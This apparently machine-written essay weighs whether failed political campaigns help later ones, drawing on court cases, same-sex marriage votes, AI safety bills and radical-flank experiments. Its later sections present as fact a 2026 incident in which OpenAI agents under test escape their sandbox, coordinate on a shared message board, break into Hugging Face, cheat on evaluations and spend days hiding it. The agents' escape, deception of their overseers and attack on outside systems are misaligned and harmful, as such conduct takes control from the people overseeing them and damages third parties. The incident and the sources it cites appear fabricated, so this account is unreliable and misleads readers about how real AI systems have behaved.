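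Depoorter thinks a defeat is most useful when the public can sympathise with the loser, the law was already unfavourable, and the judges say that legislators are free to change it. *Kelo* met all three conditions. Susette Kelo was sympathetic, earlier rulings already favoured the city, and the court told states they could set stricter limits. Depoorter contrasts her with the internet archivist who lost a 2003 challenge to longer copyright terms. That defeat energised activists, but Congress did not shorten the terms. He also accepts that a win might have served the cause better, and that reversing a ruling gives the other side a reason to mobilise.

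A failed AI safety bill does less harm than a lost lawsuit in one respect, because it sets no precedent that binds the next legislature. But it also has no obvious equivalent of Susette Kelo, because a governor who vetoes an audit requirement doesn't evict anyone.

Jules Lobel, a lawyer who told Democracy Now! (2003) that he had lost 10 or 15 cases, discusses older defeats in his book *Success Without Victory*. They include Susan B. Anthony's trial for voting illegally in 1873 and *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 case that upheld racial segregation. Both causes eventually won, but women waited another 47 years for a constitutional right to vote, and the Supreme Court did not rule against segregated schools until 1954. Over such long periods, it is hard to tell how much a lost case contributed. *Plessy* also gave segregation a firm legal basis for 58 years. Lobel believes that his organisation's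 unsuccessful lawsuits over Central America helped turn Americans against intervention there, but he was involved in the lawsuits himself and doesn't know what would have happened without them.

NeJaime has since complained that people use his article to excuse almost any lawsuit. In *Before Losing* (2025), he says he claimed only that advocates may sometimes put a loss to good use. Before suing, they should ask what a defeat would allow others to do, whether another branch of government would help them afterwards, and how supporters and the public would understand the loss.

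His main example is *United States v. Skrmetti*, the 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming care for minors. New Hampshire's legislature soon passed its first such bans, and an appeals court relied on the ruling when it let an employer exclude gender-affirming surgery from its health plan. Republicans controlled both Tennessee and the federal government, so advocates had no promising alternative venue. Conditions were better after the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 against Lilly Ledbetter, who had sued over unequal pay. Democrats won the presidency the next year, and in January 2009 President Obama signed a law that reversed the ruling.

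NeJaime suggests that advocates who expect to lose should consider suing in state courts under state law, where a defeat affects only that state. In *The Politics of Litigation*, Jeb Barnes reviewed research on four political risks of lawsuits, including backlash and the neglect of other tactics, and found little evidence about how likely they were.

### Same-sex marriage at the ballot box

Supporters of same-sex marriage lost far more often than they won in statewide votes between 1998 and May 2012, and voters put bans into about 30 state constitutions. They won all four statewide votes in November 2012, and the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. The table shows three of the later defeats.

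| Defeat | Share of the vote for same-sex marriage | What the campaign kept | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2008 | 48% | Volunteers, and evidence about which voters had changed sides | Marriages resumed in June 2013 after a lawsuit |
| Maine, November 2009 | 47% | Experienced canvassers and local groups | Supporters won with 53% in November 2012 |
| North Carolina, May 2012 | 39% | A statewide coalition, but no way for citizens to call another vote | A federal court struck down the ban in October 2014 |

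The California defeat produced the most useful knowledge. The strategist David Fleischer studied the campaign's polls and concluded that about 500,000 parents with children at home had swung towards the ban in the last weeks of the campaign, while opponents of same-sex marriage were running advertisements about what schools would teach. The ban passed by about 600,000 votes, so those parents could have decided the result.

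Canvassers in Los Angeles then went back to people who had voted for the ban and asked them why. They developed *deep canvassing* from these visits, in which the canvasser and the voter talk at greater length about their own experiences. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla later tested it in a randomised trial in Miami, and reported in 2016 that a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The trial came too late to help win same-sex marriage, but it is good evidence that people who had lost a campaign went on to develop an effective method.

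Maine comes closest to a test of whether a losing campaign helps its side win later, because the same groups fought over the same question twice. The legislature legalised same-sex marriage in May 2009, and voters repealed the law that November before it took effect. Supporters kept canvassing, talked less about legal rights and more about love and commitment, and collected over 105,000 signatures to force a new vote in 2012. They won it, with a share of the vote about six points higher than in 2009. But Gallup found that national support rose from 40% to 50% in the same period, so the Maine campaign might have won in 2012 even if it had learned nothing from 2009. The campaigns probably caused some of that national change, though nobody can say how much.

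Opponents of same-sex marriage also learned from earlier campaigns. In 2006 Arizona became the first state whose voters rejected a ban on same-sex marriage. The measure would also have denied legal recognition to unmarried couples, and the campaign against it focused on older heterosexual couples who could lose benefits. The ban's backers dropped the provision on unmarried couples, tried again in 2008 and won with 56%. In Maine a year later, the consultant who had run the campaign for California's ban won again with similar warnings about schools.

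These defeats also had large option costs. For more than four and a half years, same-sex couples in California could not marry. A legislature could not repeal a constitutional ban by passing an ordinary law, and NeJaime warned in 2011 that such bans would make another court defeat harder to use than *Bowers* had been.

The case is an imperfect guide for advocates deciding whether to act early, because opponents of same-sex marriage called most of these votes, and supporters had to fight whether or not they were ready. Their experience shows that people can recover and learn from defeats, but not that they should seek out a fight they expect to lose.

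### Money and morale

A group can use what it learns from a defeat only if it still has money and people. In *The Power of Incremental Outcomes* (2010), Devashree Gupta found that even small victories and defeats significantly affected public donations to US groups opposed to the death penalty and the groups' spending on programmes. Success initially increased both, so a losing group misses at least that increase. But outrage at a defeat can bring in donations, as it did after *Bowers*.

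Jennifer Hadden interviewed leaders of the American climate movement and concluded that it grew after a defeat because it changed its strategy in response. If she is right, a group that loses and repeats the same campaign shouldn't expect to grow.

Defeat also wears people out. In a discussion of burnout, Hannah Proctor and Astra Taylor describe the exhaustion and disillusionment that can follow big losses. Taylor, who co-founded the Debt Collective, which campaigns to cancel student debt, had felt close to burnout several times, especially in moments of defeat. An essay in the Washington Socialist argues that people can learn from failure but have to work through it together. *The pitfalls of winning* (2010), a study of two American women's suffrage organisations, notes that researchers have long disagreed about whether hostile conditions weaken movements or rouse their supporters. Both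 probably happen, and they can happen to different people in the same group.

### AI groups after a setback

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was a Washington advocacy group that wanted Congress to license the developers of the most advanced AI systems. It ran out of money and closed in 2025, after about two years. Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides and eight briefings that reached over 150 aides. They wrote a model licensing law and three narrower bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and safety planning. They also persuaded three congressional offices to change draft bills.

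Congress never came close to adopting CAIP's licensing plan, and largely ignored it rather than rejecting it in a prominent vote. The case therefore shows how a group can lose capacity when its funding stops, not how a public defeat can destroy it.

Some of what CAIP built survived. The staff collected their internal documents for any group that wanted to continue the work, and the model bills still exist. Representative Bill Foster, who spoke at a CAIP event where researchers demonstrated AI risks, later attended other AI safety events. Personal relationships were harder to pass on, since an aide who trusted someone at CAIP could no longer call them there. Former staff also knew of no other group drafting such ambitious federal laws.

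CAIP closed partly because funders held advocacy groups to high standards, but also because it had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lost two members of its founding team to disagreements about direction. Its staff didn't know how much difference their work had made, so it is hard to say how much capacity the field lost.

The groups behind SB 1047 did better after a much more public defeat. Two of its three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, and Encode received a fairly large grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. The third, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, moved towards national security and the control of AI chips. SB 53's other sponsor, the Secure AI Project, promotes AI safety bills in state legislatures and worked closely with the people who wrote New York's RAISE Act. PauseAI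 US has not achieved a pause, but by late 2025 it had more than 15 local groups and had held over 100 meetings with policymakers.

One important difference is that SB 1047's sponsors had Wiener, who stayed in office and wanted to try again. CAIP had friendly contacts in many offices, but no member of Congress had made its licensing law a personal cause. This difference fits Gelman's finding that proposals in Congress tend to disappear when their sponsors leave.

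The veto did not cause all of this growth. Funding for AI policy also rose as AI became more important, and the movement might have received just as much even if the bill had been signed. A rough estimate from 2025 put spending on direct advocacy at about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of all spending on AI safety. Public First raised four times as much for the 2026 elections, half of it from Anthropic, whose business had grown very fast.

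### Who is left to tell the story

Most accounts of useful defeats come from movements that eventually won. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits, analysed ten major American policy victories and found that they took, on average, at least 40 smaller wins over 25 to 30 years. The study covers only victories, so it leaves out movements that may have worked just as steadily for 30 years and achieved nothing.

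Suppose 100 groups campaign early and lose, and 10 of them win later. Another 100 similar groups wait, and 15 of them win. A historian who interviews the 10 groups that lost and later won will hear how much they learned from losing. Everything they say may be true, even though the groups that waited were 50% more likely to win.

NeJaime and Depoorter's work has the same problem, since they looked for defeats that helped. It shows that a defeat can help the losing side and explains how. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to follow a large sample of defeated campaigns from the day they lost, including those whose organisations closed, and compare them with similar groups that waited.

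### When capacity outlasts a defeat

A group is most likely to keep what it has built if it has money for the months after a loss. In the two-period model, suppose a defeat damages trust in a group enough to lower its later chance of success from 50% to 30%, but the skills and contacts it gained add back 15 percentage points if it stays together. If a second chance is certain and the early bill has a 20% chance of passing, trying early is worthwhile only if the chance of success after a defeat is above 37.5%. The group should therefore try early only if it is more likely than not to stay together. A donor who promises a year of funding whatever the result could do more for such a group than one who pays for a final week of advertising.

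Groups can also plan for the end of a campaign before it begins. An organiser writing in The Forge recommends giving each round of work a fixed end date, followed by time to rest, review what people learned and decide whether they still have the right jobs. This could prevent some burnout. It also gives staff time to write down what they know before they leave, and to introduce a colleague to the aides who trust them.

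A group may have some choice about how it loses. *Controlling Our Losses*, an essay on legal strategy, recalls how Elena Kagan, arguing a case for the government, told the Chief Justice that the government had a preference about how it lost. The essay advises progressive lawyers to avoid defeats that would block later cases. Advocates of an AI bill who have to give up an audit requirement can likewise say that they lacked the votes, rather than agree that audits are useless.

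Advocates also need another place to use the capacity they have built. After *Bowers*, they could turn to state courts and legislatures, whereas the coalition in North Carolina could not call another vote. An AI safety group that loses in Congress can take its bill to a state, unless Congress has overridden state laws by then.

Finally, the next attempt has to come while earlier supporters are still interested. If a fifth of 10,000 supporters lose interest each year, 8,000 remain after one year and about 3,300 after five. After a gap of 15 years, as in health reform, only about 350 would remain, and the next campaign would have to rely mostly on people who weren't involved in the last one. Wiener introduced SB 53 only a few months after the veto of SB 1047, while most of the people who had worked on the earlier bill were still available.

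## How failed demands change what counts as reasonable

A campaign that loses its staff, donors and allies may still help later campaigns if its demand makes theirs seem less extreme. Advocates usually call this shifting the Overton window, and often use the idea to justify demands that legislators are sure to refuse. But Joseph Overton's colleagues describe a slower process.

### What Overton's colleagues meant

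Overton was an engineer who became senior vice president of the Mackinac Center, a think tank in Michigan. He developed the idea in the mid-1990s. After he died in 2003, his colleague Joseph Lehman built a presentation around it, as Lehman (2009) recalled, and the name spread from there.

In The Daily Wire's *The Overton Window*, Lehman explains that we can arrange the possible policies on any subject from the most government intervention to the least. Tax rates, for example, run from 100% to zero. Legislators can safely support only part of that range, called the Overton window, because voters may remove anyone who goes far beyond what they accept.

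Politicians can move the Overton window by endorsing a policy outside it, but the Mackinac Center thinks this is rare. Usually social norms change slowly and politicians follow. Prohibition was once national law in the United States, but almost no politician would propose it now. A crisis can move the window much faster. In 2020, governments closed businesses and restricted travel in ways that, Lehman writes, people would not have tolerated a few weeks earlier. In his view, moving the window always involves persuading people to prefer a new policy or at least accept it.

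On this account, a demand does not pull opinion towards it merely by being extreme. If advocates ask for a ban on large AI models and persuade nobody, the range of policies people consider reasonable stays the same.

### Three ways a rejected demand could help

Repetition could make a demand familiar. A legislator who hears about a pause on AI development for the first time may think it absurd, but by the tenth time may see it as just another proposal. If this happens, support for the pause itself should grow over the years.

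A rejected demand could also make a milder one look better by contrast. Someone who has just refused to ban large models may see an audit requirement as a reasonable compromise. This can happen even if everyone still opposes the ban, but only if a milder proposal is available and the audience can tell its backers from the ban's.

Finally, a demand can show officials that others agree with them. Suppose 40 of 100 legislators privately want AI companies to slow down, but each will say so only after 20 colleagues have. They all stay silent. If someone persuades 20 of them to sign a joint letter, the other 20 will speak up too, although nobody has changed their mind. But if a badly drafted bill comes to a vote too early and gets only five votes, the other 35 sympathisers may conclude that they are almost alone.

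### Radicals and moderates in the civil rights movement

Researchers have mostly studied contrast, as part of the radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines tested this effect on the American civil rights movement in a 1988 book, reviewed in Morgan's *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990). For the years 1952 to 1970, Haines compared the outside income of seven organisations, ranging from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. Moderate groups' income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups' income fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had led white donors to support the moderates. He also pointed out that the major laws of 1964 and 1965 met old demands of moderate groups at a time when many black Americans seemed to be losing patience with gradual methods.

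The data are poor, since Haines had to estimate or leave out 46% of the income figures. The moderates' income might also have risen without the radicals, as more white Americans came to support civil rights. Cause and effect could run the other way, because a group that is losing donors to moderates may turn to radical tactics to get attention.

Moderates may have to create the contrast with radicals themselves. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite a study of the Texas women's movement in which publicly distancing themselves from radicals helped moderates appeal to political elites.

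### Radical tactics and radical aims

Experiments can separate the effect of radicals from that of other events at the time. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, in which 1,116 Americans read about animal rights and 1,656 read about climate change. Everyone read about one group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description stayed the same. The researchers randomly varied whether the first group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical tactics were damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars, and the alternative was peaceful marches and teach-ins.

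The table shows how people rated the moderate group.

| Rating of the moderate group | Animal rights (7-point scale), first group peaceful | Animal rights, first group radical | Climate (100-point scale), first group peaceful | Climate, first group radical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seem | 2.28 | 2.15 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with it | 4.09 | 4.44 | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for it | 5.01 | 5.25 | 69.3 | 73.2 |
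| Willingness to act for it | Not measured | Not measured | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics by one group made a more moderate group seem less radical and increased support for it, among both Republicans and Democrats. The increase was small, about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used radical tactics lost about 0.95 points of support, four times what the moderate group gained.

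Radical aims did much less for the moderates. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. The radical aim reduced support for the group that held it but had no significant effect on any rating of the moderate group. This weakens the case that calls for a pause will help milder AI bills, since PauseAI has a radical aim but uses peaceful tactics. A benefit is still possible. When the group with the radical aim was peaceful, the estimated effect of that aim was to raise support for the moderates by just under 2 points, but with this sample size the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2 points to a gain of more than 5.

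Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours contrast, because people read about the two groups in quick succession. With more time in between, the bad impression of the first group might spread to the second. The experiments also had no opponent telling participants that the groups were really the same, as lobbyists would in a real fight. Because everyone read about two groups, the experiments can't show whether the moderates would have done better on their own.

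### When contrast fails

Other experiments have found less benefit or none. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, tested reactions to a British campaign for sustainable university catering and an American campaign against fracking. Moderates gained from the radicals' presence only in the British experiment. A larger French experiment with 8,001 people, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, found no gain for a moderate climate group. Compared with a control group, people who read about extreme protests also supported climate policies less, such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and support fell further as the protests became more extreme.

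*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports a similar result from the United States. Extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. Support for the wider cause did not fall in the experiments that found a benefit for moderates, which Willer and Feinberg also worked on. Radical tactics can therefore help a moderate organisation and still hurt the policy it wants.

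Blocking roads may do less damage to a cause. In *Worth the Risk?* (2025), Joly, Wagner and Carstens showed people in Germany a news report about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry or blocked the street next to it. People disliked the blockade, but it did not significantly change their support for the activists' demands. Two thirds of the sample were men, so it was not representative. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes another study in which extreme protests hurt the activists' image but may have increased concern about climate change.

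A real campaign also provides some evidence. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) reports that support in Britain for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% around a wave of protests in 2022 by the radical group Just Stop Oil. The Fund pays for climate activism, so it has an interest in the result, and other news could have contributed to the rise.

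There is less direct evidence that radicals hurt moderates than that they hurt themselves or their cause. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen found that radicals can help or hurt moderates, and that harm is more likely when radicals use violence. Radicals don't have to be popular to help, but people must find their concerns understandable and not think they have crossed a moral line.

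### From the pause letter to Amodei's essay

These experiments can be compared with a real sequence of demands about AI. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July. Growth in capabilities best explains the letter's timing and reach. The institute had worked on AI risk for years without attracting nearly as much attention.

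On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, though none of them had signed the pause letter. In the ten weeks between the letter and the statement, nobody had released a clearly stronger model than GPT-4 and there had been no major incident, so advocacy probably deserves more of the credit than new models or incidents do. The letter had put the subject on front pages, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the danger. But the statement was also much easier to sign, because it didn't commit anyone to do anything.

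In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Safety advocates had met Prime Minister Sunak repeatedly beforehand, and he could point out that the heads of the leading companies shared their concern. This looks like the third mechanism, in which officials learn that others agree. A summit was also mild compared with a pause, so contrast may have helped. Neither would have mattered much if ChatGPT had not already brought AI to prime ministers' attention.

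In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a later summit in the same series, in Paris, that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Three months later, the US House voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. The change of government in Washington better explains this shift than growing capabilities or familiarity. If capabilities alone moved the window, it should have kept moving as models improved, and the demand for a pause was already two years old.

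In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". All three possible causes were present. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials since April, and the Hugging Face break-in happened the same month as the letter. Employees also see new models before the public does, so they may have been reacting to capabilities outsiders did not yet know about. Earlier advocacy had at least given them ready-made arguments for slowing down.

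Amodei's essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", followed on 12 September. Besides making his pledge on outside evaluators, he asked companies to coordinate the pace of progress and called for global cooperation. Altman, who had criticised the 2023 letter, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted his support. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

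Capabilities and incidents probably explain most of this change. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry". After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks. Both companies would have had these reasons to slow down even if nobody had written a letter in 2023. The clearest sign that advocacy had an effect is the phrase that Amodei and Altman share with the employees' letter, though people inside the companies may have used it earlier.

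The sequence of events is better evidence against lasting harm. OpenAI and Anthropic ignored the demand for a pause in 2023, and three and a half years later their chief executives publicly favoured slowing down. Whatever damage the failed letter did, it didn't prevent that. But they endorsed something much weaker than the original demand, with no start date, length or limit on the size of models, and their companies could benefit if rivals slowed down.

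### The case against a popular movement

If public demands can help even when they fail, safety advocates have a reason to build a movement that makes more of them, but Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that such a movement would do more harm than good. One of his reasons is that useful policies keep changing. A movement that had formed around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold of 10^25 operations, would now be defending something unworkable, and its members might see any change of goal as betrayal. Its leaders would find a new goal hard to justify because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can point to road deaths when they move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht expects people with simpler grievances against technology companies to take over the movement.

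He also thinks a funded movement would make existing public support less convincing to officials. By his account, senators voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was genuine, with Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn among its most visible champions. A senator who receives 5,000 calls cares less about those 5,000 votes than about the many other voters who may feel the same. If the calls come from a campaign that AI safety donors set up, they are weak evidence of what other voters think.

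Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. He doubts this is possible in AI safety, where the same donors may fund both. He would rather have narrow organisations that speak for particular groups, as Encode does for young people.

Organisers replied in Transformer. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said Congress will act on AI one way or another, and the constituencies that organise will shape the result. He thinks AI safety advocates can never match the industry's money and influence unless they join forces with people who worry about jobs, surveillance and children. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, agreed that campaigners should start from those worries, and said advocates who refuse are "not getting anywhere". Akshyae Singh, who trains content creators to talk about AI risk, complained that people in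 the field rarely try anything without concrete proof that it will work.

The moratorium vote supports Leicht's view that unorganised public support can be powerful. SB 1047 supports McCoy's view, since the governor vetoed the bill even though a poll found 62% of Californians in favour. Neither case shows what a large, openly funded movement would do. PauseAI also opposed the moratorium, but Leicht considers its contribution too small beside Bannon's to have damaged the campaign's credibility.

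Sherman's own career shows how hard it can be to keep moderates and radicals apart. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. The Center distanced itself quickly, as the Texas moderates had done, but opponents can still point out that it hired him.

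### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

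Research on radical flanks suggests that violence against a person is the type of act most likely to hurt moderates, and the suspect's messages let opponents link the attack to a peaceful group. Transformer draws a different lesson, that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn people's anger into political action. It notes that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence one might expect if existential warnings reliably radicalised people. That is somewhat reassuring about warnings in general, though a single attacker is enough to damage a small movement.

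Public reaction was mixed. Some people on Instagram and Reddit celebrated the attack, many under their full names, while people who worked on AI condemned it. Comments like these come from a self-selected few. Transformer also cites an NBC News poll in which voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the US immigration enforcement agency. The poll shows that AI was unpopular, but it did not measure whether the attack changed anyone's opinion of those who want to restrict AI. Measuring that would require polling like that done around the Just Stop Oil protests, with the same questions asked about PauseAI and a more moderate group before and after 10 April. Altman himself endorsed slowing down five months after the attack, so it at least did not make the subject impossible for him to discuss.

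### Different windows for different parties

By 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI. Axios quoted him as saying the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. On the left, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had already introduced their bill to halt data centre construction.

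Lehman's definition allows the Overton window to differ between parties, because their politicians answer to different voters. Support for slowing AI could rise overall while falling among Republicans. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate, some of them Republican, could then become harder to pass even as advocates say the window has moved in their favor.

Trump's statements are weaker evidence about Republican voters than they may seem. The window is the range of policies politicians can support without risking re-election, and the Constitution bars him from another term. Blackburn, a Republican, helped defeat the moratorium, and the conservatives in Engagious' groups disliked "more regulation" in general but supported government testing of AI. Republican voters may therefore accept more AI regulation than Trump does. But a Republican senator who agrees with them still has to consider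 whether Trump would back a challenger in the next primary.

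## What waiting costs

A group that holds its bill back for two years will face different politics when it returns. The parties may have taken positions that are hard to abandon, and companies will probably have more money and more allies in government. In the two-period model, these changes lower w, the chance of success after waiting.

Companies start lobbying before anyone proposes a safety bill. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, counted 299 federal lobbyists working for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024. He thought most would have been employed anyway, working on issues such as copyright and electricity. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Officials who have heard mostly from companies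 may judge later proposals by what the companies told them. Industry has also increased its election spending, although critics of SB 1047 partly blame the bill for that.

A second attempt may also be too slow to keep up with AI development. In May 2025 Green-Lowe estimated that, even with strong support from both parties, Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass a law, and an agency would then have to hire staff, write rules and give companies time to comply. A bill introduced that month might therefore change companies' behaviour by October 2027, 29 months later. On the same schedule, a bill introduced in January 2027 might do so by June 2029. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators in September 2026 that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained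 AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). If he is right, the rules would come too late for the first of these systems. States can be much faster, as SB 53 took effect about a year after Wiener introduced it.

### Policy windows and focusing events

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington to explain why a good proposal can stall for years. Problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Experts may agree on a solution while nobody in power cares about the problem, or voters may demand action when no workable bill exists. A *policy window* opens when all three come together, often after a disaster or an election, and someone has to use it by attaching a proposal to the problem. The window closes when officials feel they have done enough, when an attempt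 fails and they don't want to spend more time on it, or when the news turns to other subjects.

Kingdon's account supports early attempts more than silence. Advocates spend years giving speeches and introducing bills they do not expect to pass, so that colleagues are used to the idea when there is a chance to enact it. Kingdon called this "softening up".

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called the disasters that open policy windows *focusing events*. These are sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills, and bills similar to the Oil Pollution Act had failed for years. It passed the act 17 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Hurricanes changed federal policy less than earthquakes did, partly because an organised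 community of scientists and engineers worked on earthquakes and had proposals to offer.

Many focusing events lead to no law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Congress did not pass a significant gun safety law until 2022, after another school massacre. It is hard to say how often disasters lead to no law, because people are more likely to remember the ones that changed something.

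### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls and compromised parts of its own research systems and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

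According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for the week of 7 to 13 July. METR's president, Chris Painter, later told the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it. OpenAI admitted in its report that it had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

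The break-in fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and most officials learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible at the same time as the public, on 21 July. But it injured nobody, so legislators had no victims to speak for.

### Inquiries, bills and an accord

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not apply to the event that prompted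 it.

In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions. OpenAI itself called for mandatory national rules, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. On 29 September six companies signed the White House accord. At Hawley's hearing the next day, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it as unenforceable because companies could stop being "morally bound". The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

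By then Congress had almost no time left to act before the November elections. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator John Kennedy, a Republican with his own kill switch bill, said a broader AI law "would be impossible" before the elections and probably in the weeks after them (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*).

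California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October and sued the company in state court on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified.

None of the federal bills had become law by the start of December, but that was only a little over four months after the disclosure. The law that followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill took much longer.

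### What the response took from earlier efforts

If failed attempts prepare the ground for later ones, their texts and people should turn up in the response to the break-in. Some did.

| Document | Connection to earlier efforts | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Grew out of a June draft that copied some of SB 53's transparency rules | Strong, but the draft came before the break-in |
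| AI Kill Switch Act, July | Shutdown duty and $100 million computing-cost test, as in SB 1047; 15-day incident reports, as in SB 53 | Plausible; the similarities could be coincidence |
| Open letter to AI companies, 4 September | Written by the authors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws | Strong |
| California's lawsuit, 16 November | Relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, which are both older than SB 53 | None apparent |

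The open letter came from Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes their proposal that companies jointly negotiate an agreement on the pace of AI development, which outsiders would verify. Wiener and Bores could still work together and get press coverage after the veto of SB 1047 and Bores's primary defeat less than three months before the letter.

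Other earlier work went unused. Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced a bill in April that combined more than 20 old proposals, but by late November no committee had voted on it. CAIP's main strategy, as Green-Lowe described it, was to get legislation ready, talk to people about it and wait for a crisis. But CAIP ran out of money the year before the crisis came, and public accounts of the new bills do not mention its licensing law. This strategy therefore needs donors who will keep funding it until a crisis comes.

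Researchers also supplied much of what Congress used, and they did not need to have lost an earlier campaign to do so. METR and Redwood established what the agents had done, and the witnesses at Hawley's hearing included the heads of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

### The case for more advocates

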